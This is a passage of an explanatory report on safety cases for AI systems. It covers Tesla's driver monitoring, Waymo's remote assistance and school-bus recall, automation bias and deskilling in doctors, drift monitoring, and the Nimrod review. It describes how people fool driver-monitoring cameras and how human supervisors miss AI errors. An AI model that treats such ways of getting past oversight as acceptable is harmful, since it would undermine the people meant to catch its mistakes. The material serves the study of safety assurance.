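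Investigators could determine how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that it was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 where it was visible for at least ten. In 82 per cent of 135 incidents, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all, despite having met Tesla's own criteria for paying attention.

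The crash figures can't be used to calculate m, because a driver who corrects Autopilot in time has no crash to report. They do show that Tesla's attention checks were a poor test of whether a driver was ready to act. NHTSA also criticised the design for discouraging driver involvement. Autopilot resisted manual steering and switched its own steering off when the driver adjusted the wheel. The rival systems NHTSA tested resumed steering by themselves after the driver's adjustment.

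#### Did the 2023 recall work?

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's warnings and controls. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 98.8 per cent of the cars had the new software by January 2026.

There is much less evidence that Tesla's Autopilot update made drivers attentive. NHTSA opened an inquiry four months after the recall, citing 20 crashes of updated cars (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Part of the remedy was optional, and drivers could easily reverse it. NHTSA also tested updated cars with the cabin camera covered and was "unable to identify a difference" in when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

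Twenty crashes can't show whether the crash rate fell, especially since Tesla doesn't learn of every crash involving Autopilot. The camera test is stronger evidence because it shows that the update left at least one weakness unfixed. Michigan Public (2024) reports that NHTSA also asked Tesla which staff evaluated human behaviour, what their qualifications were and whether their jobs still existed.

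#### Why monitoring is difficult

A camera can monitor a driver's attention more directly than a steering-wheel sensor, but Ford's camera system could still miss distraction. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes in which Fords hit stationary cars at over 70 mph, killing three people. Ford's software reset its distraction timer whenever the driver glanced at the road, so a driver could look away repeatedly without an alert. It also couldn't distinguish watching the road from watching a phone held in the same line of sight. Better software could fix both problems, for example by adding up glances over a longer period.

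A driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else would be harder to detect. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who studies automated driving, told Fortune (2024) that no monitoring technology can force a person to pay attention.

Some drivers also try to defeat the monitor. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes 43 videos, collected by NBC News, that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that owners have fooled the cabin camera with sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of themselves. One owner who sleeps while the car drives said "the taboo has fallen away" as the system has improved. The videos can't show how common sleeping at the wheel is, but he describes the same mechanism that raises m in the fracture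 example.

The Dutch regulator approved Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April 2026, and drivers there must pass a tutorial and a quiz before they switch it on. This may correct a misunderstanding about what the car can do, but it is unlikely to keep drivers alert after many uneventful trips.

### What remote assistants can and can't do

Driverless cars have no driver to take over, but their operators employ people who help remotely. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, covers seven American companies. Their remote assistants generally answer queries from the car or suggest what it should do, while the software controls the steering and brakes. Tesla also lets its assistants drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. At Waymo, only a US-based response team can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of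 remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

Remote agents don't watch each car all the time. In February, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). The connection is also too slow for emergencies. A signal takes an average of 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a Waymo car and an agent in the United States, and 250 milliseconds for an agent overseas. A car at 40 mph travels about 4.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, and the agent then has to understand the scene and send an answer back.

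A safety case can count remote assistants as a safeguard when a car is stuck behind a parked lorry, but not when it has failed to see a pedestrian. Assistants can also help after a collision. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, an agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

A remote assistant can also turn a correct decision into a wrong one. According to the NTSB, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. All seven companies had told Markey's office that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but Waymo's software followed it in this case.

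Markey's report uses this case to question whether the agent had an American driving licence or saw outdated information. It also criticises Waymo for employing agents in the Philippines, but this agent was in Michigan. More fundamentally, none of the seven companies would disclose how often its cars get human help, so outsiders can't tell how much of a fleet's safety record depends on the assistants.

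### Doctors who accept wrong advice

Researchers can measure automation bias more directly in medicine, because they can deliberately give doctors wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate on a standard scale how suspicious mammograms looked. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

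| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got more than half of their ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. This implies an m of 55 to 80 per cent. Some of those ratings might have been wrong without any suggestion, and a wrong rating doesn't always mean a missed cancer. On the other hand, 30 per cent of the suggestions in the main test were wrong. Real tools usually err less often, which could make doctors less watchful than the volunteers.

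Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its wrong advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 AI-trained doctors in Pakistan six written cases and advice from a language model. Half of the doctors got correct advice throughout, while the others got wrong advice in three cases. The doctors given some wrong advice scored 73.3 per cent, compared with 84.9 per cent for the rest. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Since only half of the cases contained wrong advice, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large.

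The clinicians in the Kenyan study likewise filtered out the language model's harmful advice less than half the time.

In an Imperial College London simulation study, *Evaluating the human safety net* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2023), researchers gave 38 intensive-care doctors safe and unsafe treatment recommendations for simulated sepsis patients and tracked where the doctors looked. Most doctors rejected the unsafe recommendations, and many asked for a senior colleague's help. They looked at the unsafe recommendations for longer than at the safe ones, but did not go back to the patient's charts and monitors to check them. A few accepted unsafe advice after encouragement from a researcher playing the bedside nurse.

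The difference in tasks may partly explain the contrast with the mammography experiment. A doctor can recognise a dangerously high drug dose from general knowledge, whereas a slightly wrong mammogram rating looks much like a correct one. Doctors in a simulation also know that they are being observed. The result supports counting a doctor as a control against extreme doses, but it provides little evidence about subtler errors.

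### Loss of skill

Supervisors may also become less able to do the task themselves. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

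The study didn't randomise doctors to AI exposure. It compared different patients in two periods, and staffing or workload may have changed between those periods. It can't separate lost skill from lower effort on days when the software was off. All 19 doctors were experienced, so it doesn't show what would happen to trainees who had never worked without AI.

The software helps doctors while it is on. *Real-Time Computer-Aided Detection of Colorectal Neoplasia During Colonoscopy* (Hassan, Spadaccini and colleagues, 2023) combined 21 randomised trials and found that with the software, doctors detected adenomas in 44.0 per cent of patients, compared with 35.9 per cent without it. A hospital could reasonably accept some loss of doctors' unaided skill in return for that gain. But it could no longer assume in its safety case that doctors would perform at their old level during an outage.

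### Who should look first?

If a doctor sees the image and the software's answer together, the answer can influence where the doctor looks and what they consider. If the doctor records a judgement before seeing the answer, that judgement is independent of the software. The hospital can then compare the two and measure how often each corrects the other. Pathologists' second reads made this possible in the NHS prostate trial.

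However, reading first can also lead people to reject correct AI answers. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested both orders on 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded an answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether or not it was right. In the formula, reading first can therefore reduce m but raise w. It suits software that makes dangerous errors a person can recognise, and is less well suited to software that is much more accurate than the person.

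The order in which doctors see an AI's opinion and form their own may matter less for written cases. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports on 70 doctors who were given a chatbot designed for collaboration. Those who saw its opinion first scored 85 per cent and those who saw it second scored 82 per cent, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Doctors with only conventional resources scored 75 per cent.

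### When people and software do better together

Several other trials found a benefit. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 92 doctors to make decisions about treatment and further care with or without a language model. Doctors with the model scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it. In the Swedish mammography trial, screening with AI detected more cancers without increasing false alarms.

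But an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), found almost no benefit for diagnosis. Doctors with the language model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it evidently failed to use much of its good advice.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments from many fields, helps explain the mixed results. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. So a trial in which AI improves doctors' scores supports using the tool, but it doesn't show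 that the doctors are catching the tool's errors.

Some interface designs make people more critical of an AI's suggestions. In a study of 199 people, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made users decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but people liked the most effective ones least. Airports insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans, and hospitals could similarly insert a few test cases with known errors. This would keep doctors alert and give the hospital a direct estimate of m.

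### Reducing supervision in stages

A pilot program in Utah reduces human supervision in stages. Since 5 October 2026, Nolla Health's AI has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the harm from a mistake.

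The first stage can prevent a bad prescription from reaching a patient, while the second can only detect it later, though perhaps soon enough to stop the treatment. Both stages also provide a little evidence about p. If the physician finds no errors in the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. After 500 patients without an error, that limit falls to 0.6 per cent.

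Those limits assume that the physician notices every error. If the physician misses half of them, the limits double to about 6 and 1.2 per cent. The weekly sample is an even weaker check. Suppose the AI treats 200 patients a week, gets one prescription in 100 wrong, and the physician checks 20 of the patients. A wrong prescription would appear in the sample about once every five weeks, and about ten patients would receive one in that time. If the physician noticed only half of the errors in the sample, it would take ten weeks on average to catch one, and about 20 patients would be affected.

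## What happens to the safety case when the software or its surroundings change?

A safety case covers a particular version of the software in a particular setting, and either can change. A developer may release an update that alters how a car or a diagnostic tool behaves. Or the software may stay the same while a city closes a road, a hospital buys a new scanner or a clinic starts to see older patients. Some of the evidence in the safety case then no longer applies, even though the written argument looks as sound as before.

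### The update that made cars pass school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the signals go off. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains how a software release in August 2025 led the company's cars to break this rule. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The new release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. Afterwards, the software sometimes registered a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

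The older feature hadn't caused this behaviour before the release. The danger came from combining that feature with the new predictions, so testing each separately could have missed it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The August release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | Waymo's monitoring picks up the first known case |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to issue a fix outside the normal release schedule |
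| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

NHTSA's investigation began with a media report about a car in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the car came out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped bus near students getting off, and turned left around it.

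Most of the other documented cases come from Austin, where the school district has cameras on all 519 buses. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, lists 19 violations since the start of the school year. One car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five violations came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. Waymo only began installing the fix that day, so some of those cars may still have had the old software.

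The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road for the roughly eight hours each school day when buses were running, but Waymo disagreed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Stopping would have been costly, but unlike the fix, it didn't depend on Waymo diagnosing the fault correctly.

### Did the fix work?

In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. The total number of violations was 24 by mid-January.

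In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), quoting the agency's filing, reports that "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The total number of incidents is confidential. NHTSA has not found that the fix failed, and Waymo says its cars have received no citations since March.

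Most of the incidents could have happened after the fix even if it lowered the rate, because the period after it was much longer. The August release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished installing the fix, and the query came nearly a year after that. Suppose there were 15 incidents in those nine weeks and 25 in the roughly 35 school weeks that followed. Most would have come after the fix, but the rate would have fallen from 1.7 a week to 0.7.

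The fix also addressed only one reason for passing a bus, which was that the software prioritized getting out of the way over staying stopped. The Austin car that passed a bus in January 2026 on a remote assistant's bad advice had stopped first, so the fix may have worked as designed. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that five other vehicles passed the same bus. Correcting one defect through a recall is not enough for a safety case, which has to cover every way the car could pass a stopped bus, including on bad advice from staff.

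### How many clean stops would prove it?

Suppose that one encounter in 1,000 went wrong before the fix. The formula for fatal crashes also works here, with encounters in place of miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate has fallen, the cars need n encounters without a violation, where:

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ = 0.05

n ≈ 3,000

If one car passes a bus during the test, the requirement rises to about 4,700 encounters. Even 3,000 clean encounters would show only that the rate is below the old one. Showing that it is ten times lower would take 30,000 clean encounters.

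The parking-lot test was far too small to show that the fix worked. Even if each of the two cars had met a bus every minute for four hours, for a total of 480 encounters, cars with the original fault would still have had a 62 per cent chance of a perfect score. A test of this size can reveal a fix that fails often, but it can't reliably detect a rare failure.

A large fleet could meet 3,000 stopped buses fairly quickly. But if the fix had done nothing, those encounters would include about three violations, possibly with children in the road. Engineers can test the fix in simulation without that danger, provided they include the circumstances that cause the failure.

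The rate at which Waymo's cars illegally pass stopped school buses is not public. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had met a stopped school bus, which would let the agency calculate rates before and after the fix. Outsiders have only counts of violations, and Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that these are too low because many places have no cameras on their buses. A comparison with human drivers lacks the same data. Austin's cameras now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, but nobody has published how many stopped buses human drivers or Waymo's cars meet.

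### Measurements tied to claims

UL 4600 addresses this problem with safety performance indicators. Each one combines a measurement with a threshold and is tied to a particular claim in the safety case. For the claim that a car stays stopped until a school bus turns off its signals, the measurement could be the number of violations per 10,000 encounters. If that number exceeds the threshold, the developer has to treat the claim as doubtful and find the cause of the violations, even if nobody has been hurt. The recalled fault, for example, caused no collisions.

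An indicator can also fail for the same reason as the software. If the software wrongly classifies a bus's signals as off, the car may log its pass as ordinary overtaking. Developers therefore need some evidence that doesn't depend on the car's classification, such as footage from the buses or staff reviews of a sample of encounters.

They also need to decide in advance what happens when an indicator crosses its threshold. Waymo took 38 days after the first known violation to decide to issue a fix. According to NHTSA, its cars were driving about two million miles a week in October 2025. At that rate, an event that occurs once in a million miles would happen about 11 times in 38 days.

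### Approving medical updates in advance

US federal law doesn't require a driverless-car company to get approval before it updates its software. A medical device manufacturer normally needs a new FDA clearance or approval for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA requirement protects patients from untested updates, but it also discourages manufacturers from retraining a model that has become less accurate.

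Since a change in the law in December 2022, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The agency's guidance, which it finalised in December 2024 for AI software, recommends three parts:

- a description of each planned change, including whether every hospital will get the same version
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it against fixed criteria and releasing it
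- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of how the changes could affect one another

The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol. It might retrain a brain-bleed detector to raise its sensitivity, or adapt the detector to another make of scanner. It can't use the plan to change the device's intended use, for example from reordering a radiologist's queue to making the diagnosis alone. If a retrained model fails the tests, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

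The third part of the plan is meant to catch problems like Waymo's, in which a change to one function disrupted another, but it can do so only if someone anticipates the interaction.

The main objection to these plans is that the FDA reviews the tests before the new model exists and doesn't have to see the results before the model is used on patients, so the quality of the protocol matters a great deal. Suppose a manufacturer retrains a model 20 times, and each version detects 90 per cent of cases in the long run. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will typically detect about 95 of 100 test cases through luck alone. A manufacturer that picks a version this way needs new test cases to measure that version's real detection rate.

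Small losses can also accumulate over successive updates, as they can over a chain of predicates. Comparing every version with the one the FDA reviewed prevents this. The law already requires that comparison when another product uses the device as its predicate.

### When the hospital changes its equipment

A change control plan covers the manufacturer's changes to the software, but changes to a hospital's other systems can also affect the software's results. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast-screening site that installed a routine upgrade to its mammography system. The upgrade altered the contrast and processing of the images, and the unchanged AI tool began to flag nearly half of all mammograms, three times as many as before. A new threshold for the upgraded system brought the number back to the expected level while keeping sensitivity high.

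Staff noticed this problem because it gave them more work. If the upgrade had lowered the tool's scores, it would have flagged fewer women, and the first sign of the problem might have been a cancer diagnosed months later.

In the College's other example, the AI itself changed. A hospital updated software that measures lung nodules, small growths that doctors monitor in case they are cancer, and compared both versions on the same scans. The two versions counted different numbers of nodules in 80 per cent of cases. In about 20 per cent of patients, the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up. The audit didn't establish which version was right, but a mismatch is dangerous even if the new version is better. Doctors look for growth between scans, and a nodule can seem to grow or shrink because two versions measured it differently. Running the old scan through the new software would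 separate real growth from the effect of the update.

Since October 2024, British rules have required hospitals to list the software that helps them interpret X-rays and other images made with ionising radiation. The list includes the current version and the year it was installed, but a hospital will need the exact date to connect a sudden change in results to an update.

### Auditing a tool that looks for collapsed lungs

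The College also describes an example audit of software that detects pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). The hospital first runs the software in "shadow mode", without showing clinicians its results. Auditors compare its output with the radiologists' reports, and expert radiologists settle the disagreements. This shows how many cases the software would have caught that the radiologists missed. The hospital then repeats the audit once clinicians can see the results, and again at intervals.

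The College suggests, as an example, that a hospital might investigate if disagreement between the software and radiologists rose from 3 to 8 per cent over two audits. That rise could easily be chance if each audit covered 100 X-rays (from three disagreements to eight), but is very unlikely to be chance if each covered 500 (from 15 to 40).

The protocol counts an X-ray as correctly cleared whenever the software and the report agree that there is no pneumothorax, even if both missed one. In shadow mode, the two judgements are at least independent. Once radiologists can see the software's answer, automation bias could make them miss more cases and so raise the agreement rate. To check for this, the hospital could ask another radiologist to reread a sample of the X-rays on which the software and the report agreed.

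### Diagnoses that arrive late or never

"Drift" means changes after release that make a model's training data a poorer guide to the cases it now handles. For example, the patient population may get older, or doctors may start to refer milder cases. A drift detector compares a batch of recent data, such as this month's images or scores, with an earlier batch, whereas an out-of-distribution detector judges one input at a time. Drift detectors can raise an alarm before anyone knows the true diagnoses, but the changes they detect may be harmless, and they can miss a serious loss of accuracy.

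A change in the share of patients the software flags is a common warning sign, but the change can be small even when the software misses many more ill patients. Suppose a hospital scans 1,000 people a month, 50 of whom are ill, with software that has 90 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity. It flags about 93 people and misses five who are ill. If sensitivity falls to 70 per cent, it misses 15 but still flags about 83 people. The hospital could easily attribute the drop in flags to chance or to a month with fewer ill patients.

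Technical monitoring may not reveal the problem either. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, a review of 44 studies from many fields, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) point out that a model can become less accurate while its processor and memory use look normal. They also find that monitoring tools are rarely connected to the people accountable for acting on a warning. The College's answer is to put a named person in charge of monitoring each department's AI, with regular reports to the clinical director.

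The only direct way to test the software's accuracy is to compare its answers with the true diagnoses, which come too late for some diseases. If a missed cancer takes 18 months to come to light and the manufacturer updates the software every six months, the hospital will learn about each version's misses three versions later. It will never learn about some misses, because patients move away or die of something else. The hospital discovers false alarms much sooner because doctors investigate flagged patients. If it adjusts its threshold in response to the errors it can see, it may therefore reduce false alarms but miss more disease.

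Successful treatment can also make a correct alert look like a false alarm. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early enough to prevent the illness, the patient's record will show an alert but no sepsis. If the manufacturer retrained the model on such records, the model would learn not to flag the kind of patients its alerts had helped most.

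## Who checks a safety case, and how are its flaws found?

The people who write a safety case usually work for an organisation that wants the system approved. Critics argue that this leads them to collect evidence that the system is safe and overlook evidence that it isn't. An outside reviewer can catch what the writers missed, but only by examining the argument and its evidence, not just the organisation's procedures.

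### The Nimrod fire

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft with no fire suppression system. The Nimrod's recent safety case had missed this danger.

The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), reports that BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up that safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the inquiry's finding that the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record was becoming a poorer guide to the risk, because the fleet had a history of fuel leaks, the aircraft were ageing, and the air force was using them more heavily.

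Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, described other failings in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base helped write the safety case, and few people there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, when about 40 per cent of the risks, including the fatal one, were still open or poorly controlled.

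An earlier inquiry, into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, had heard similar complaints. A former railway inspector testified that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" without checking what happened in practice, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

### Bad practice or a bad idea?

Nancy Leveson, an aerospace engineering professor at MIT, thinks safety cases have a more basic problem than poor work. Her paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. Her main objection, as *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises it, is that making such an argument encourages confirmation bias, in which people seek evidence for a conclusion they have already reached. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) says research has shown that it is extremely difficult,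 perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias.

Leveson also warns of a "Paperwork Culture", in which staff spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it so (MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*). She criticises the effort that goes into assuring a system after its design is complete (*Nancy's White Papers*). By then, engineers may find a hazard too expensive to design out and have to rely on operating procedures, which are usually weaker controls.

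Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, replies that the Nimrod safety case was a seriously flawed example. He accepts that confirmation bias is a danger, but says this is why British and Australian offshore regulators rigorously challenge what companies submit. He helped develop both countries' systems, so he has a stake in their reputation. He adds that detailed safety rules also depend on an unproven claim that anyone who follows them will be safe.

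Leveson compares safety cases with the US Navy's safety programme for nuclear submarines. Wilkinson objects that a navy can write detailed rules for a few similar classes of submarine, whereas oil companies run many kinds of platform. Driverless cars are more like the platforms because companies use different sensors and software. However, a rule about stopping for pedestrians could apply to every driverless car.

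Haddon-Cave himself considers safety cases "invaluable" when used properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", making them much shorter, and having the military write them in-house, with a major role for those who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also agreed with two York researchers that safety cases should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe". In *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), he welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. The MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, a British military aviation manual, now uses the Nimrod safety case as an example of what to avoid.

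His remedies would help hospitals, where nurses and technicians often know about hazards that a manufacturer can't see. They would do less for robotaxi companies, which already write their own safety cases. The employees who write them know the system well, but their employer has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

Explicit arguments make some flaws easier to find. Outsiders could see that a failure limit for the SMIRK pedestrian detector rose from 1 to 3 per cent between the requirements and the results, because its developers had published both.

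### Do safety cases make systems safer?

Nobody has rigorously shown that safety cases work. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor", having found mostly interviews, literature reviews and accounts of successful projects. This conclusion goes against their own interest, since all three work at the University of York, where researchers devised the GSN notation and the AMLAS method for safety cases.

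Wilkinson quotes a 2003 review of Britain's offshore rules, which found "good support" for the view that safety cases had improved the identification and control of hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically. Views on safety culture were mixed, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. The review covered perceived benefits, which are weaker evidence than accident rates. Leveson, by contrast, claims that offshore oil and some other industries with safety cases have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson says that she gives no source and that North Sea data don't support her claim.

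Major accidents are so rare that it is hard to test whether safety cases reduce them. If safety cases halved the accident rate, researchers comparing two equally large groups of companies, one with safety cases and one without, would have to wait for nearly 70 major accidents to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The companies would also differ in other ways, and few would pay to do the safety work on one system twice for an experiment.

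Habli and colleagues think it is more useful to ask whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, since the same money could pay for more testing. They want researchers to observe how safety cases change what engineers do. Such studies could show fairly quickly whether writing a safety case leads a team to find and fix hazards, even if nobody can measure the effect on deaths.

### Writing down the reasons for doubt

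*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a method that tries to counter confirmation bias by making authors argue against their own safety case. They must record "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim may be false or its support inadequate. For each defeater, they must then show that it is mistaken, change the system or the argument to deal with it, or openly accept it as a remaining risk. They can also write a counter-case, a full argument that the system is unsafe.

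A safety-case guide for autonomous systems by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. One kind, a rebutting defeater, is a reason to believe that a claim is false. For example, if SMIRK were claimed to miss no more than 7 per cent of nearby pedestrians, whatever they look like, a rebutting defeater would be that it misses an estimated 8.8 per cent of construction workers. The developers could answer this defeater by retraining both networks and testing them on new figures, or by excluding roads where people are working.

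An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt a claim that may still be true. Suppose a hospital claims that radiologists catch nine in ten of the brain bleeds its software misses. Its evidence is how well they read scans without the software. The defeater is that they may read less carefully once the software has cleared a scan. The hospital could answer it by planting test scans and measuring how often the radiologists miss a bleed.

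Defeaters help only if somebody thinks of them. The Nimrod safety case could have listed pages of minor doubts and still not mentioned fuel reaching a hot pipe. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops at which outside experts looked for defeaters in their model arguments. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) uses a checklist instead. The team, from the University of Warwick and the driving-software company Wayve, considers people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment at each of three stages: requirements, testing and use after launch. A checklist makes it harder to forget a whole category, but it doesn't make a company's own staff more eager to find faults.

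### Can confidence be a number?

Some researchers want to attach a probability to each claim and calculate how confident a reader should be in the conclusion. Suppose the top claim depends on 50 smaller ones, all of which must be true, and engineers are 99 per cent confident in each. If the doubts are independent, confidence in all 50 is:

0.99⁵⁰ = 61%

If all the doubts come from one possible mistake, such as an inaccurate simulator, the answer is still 99 per cent. The answer therefore depends heavily on how the doubts are related, which engineers rarely know.

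The 99 per cent is also hard to justify. Statistics can support a confidence level for a crash rate, but engineers have no comparable way to calculate the chance that they have overlooked a hazard. The Nimrod team assumed its aircraft was safe, so it would probably have chosen a high number.

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results in practice. It also reports that proponents usually offer an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment or historical study. A better test would be to collect many claims that engineers had rated at 99 per cent confidence and count how many turned out to be false.

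Assurance 2.0 uses probabilities only after reviewers have judged the logic sound. It uses them mainly for less critical systems, where a developer may accept less confidence in return for less work, and for weighing the doubts that remain. Bloomfield and colleagues call the "calculus of confidence" a research topic, and say that in many situations reviewers will simply have to judge whether the remaining doubts are significant.

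### Who reviews the argument, and who pays?

Independent review is more common for medical devices than for American robotaxis or for software that a hospital has just installed.

| Product | Who checks the evidence | Who pays | What outsiders can usually read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis under UN or EU rules | A national authority, often with a technical service | Mostly the manufacturer, through fees | Little of the safety case |
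| Robotaxis in the United States | The company, and any assessor it hires | The company | Crash reports, recall filings and whatever the company publishes |
| Medical devices in the United States | FDA, for devices that need its authorisation | Manufacturers' fees and taxpayers | A summary of the evidence |
| Medical devices in the EU | A notified body, except for the lowest-risk devices | The manufacturer | Little, except for the highest-risk devices |
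| Health software in English hospitals | Clinical safety officers for the manufacturer and the hospital | The manufacturer and the hospital | Usually neither safety case |

An assessor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, because a strict one may lose business. EU device makers can choose among notified bodies, although national governments designate and supervise these bodies. American manufacturers also pay fees to the FDA but can't take their applications to another regulator. A hospital's clinical safety officer doesn't depend on the manufacturer for income, but may find it awkward to reject software that senior managers have already bought.

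An independent assessor can still check the wrong thing. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave complained that audits of military safety cases generally looked at process rather than substance. UL 4600 calls for independent assessment, but American law doesn't require robotaxi companies to follow it. When a company announces that it has passed an audit, outsiders need to know whether the auditors tested the evidence for its safety claims or only confirmed that staff followed procedures. Assessors also need honest information, which Cruise didn't give NHTSA after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

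Companies have some good reasons to keep safety cases secret, since a full one could reveal designs to competitors or weaknesses to attackers. They could still publish their main claims, numerical limits, test results and the assessor's unresolved objections. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited third parties check the safety cases of AI systems, and that a registry keep the verified versions. Oversight bodies could then compare systems and see what changed after an update, but the public would benefit only if it also had access to the registry.

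### Can language models help with the review?

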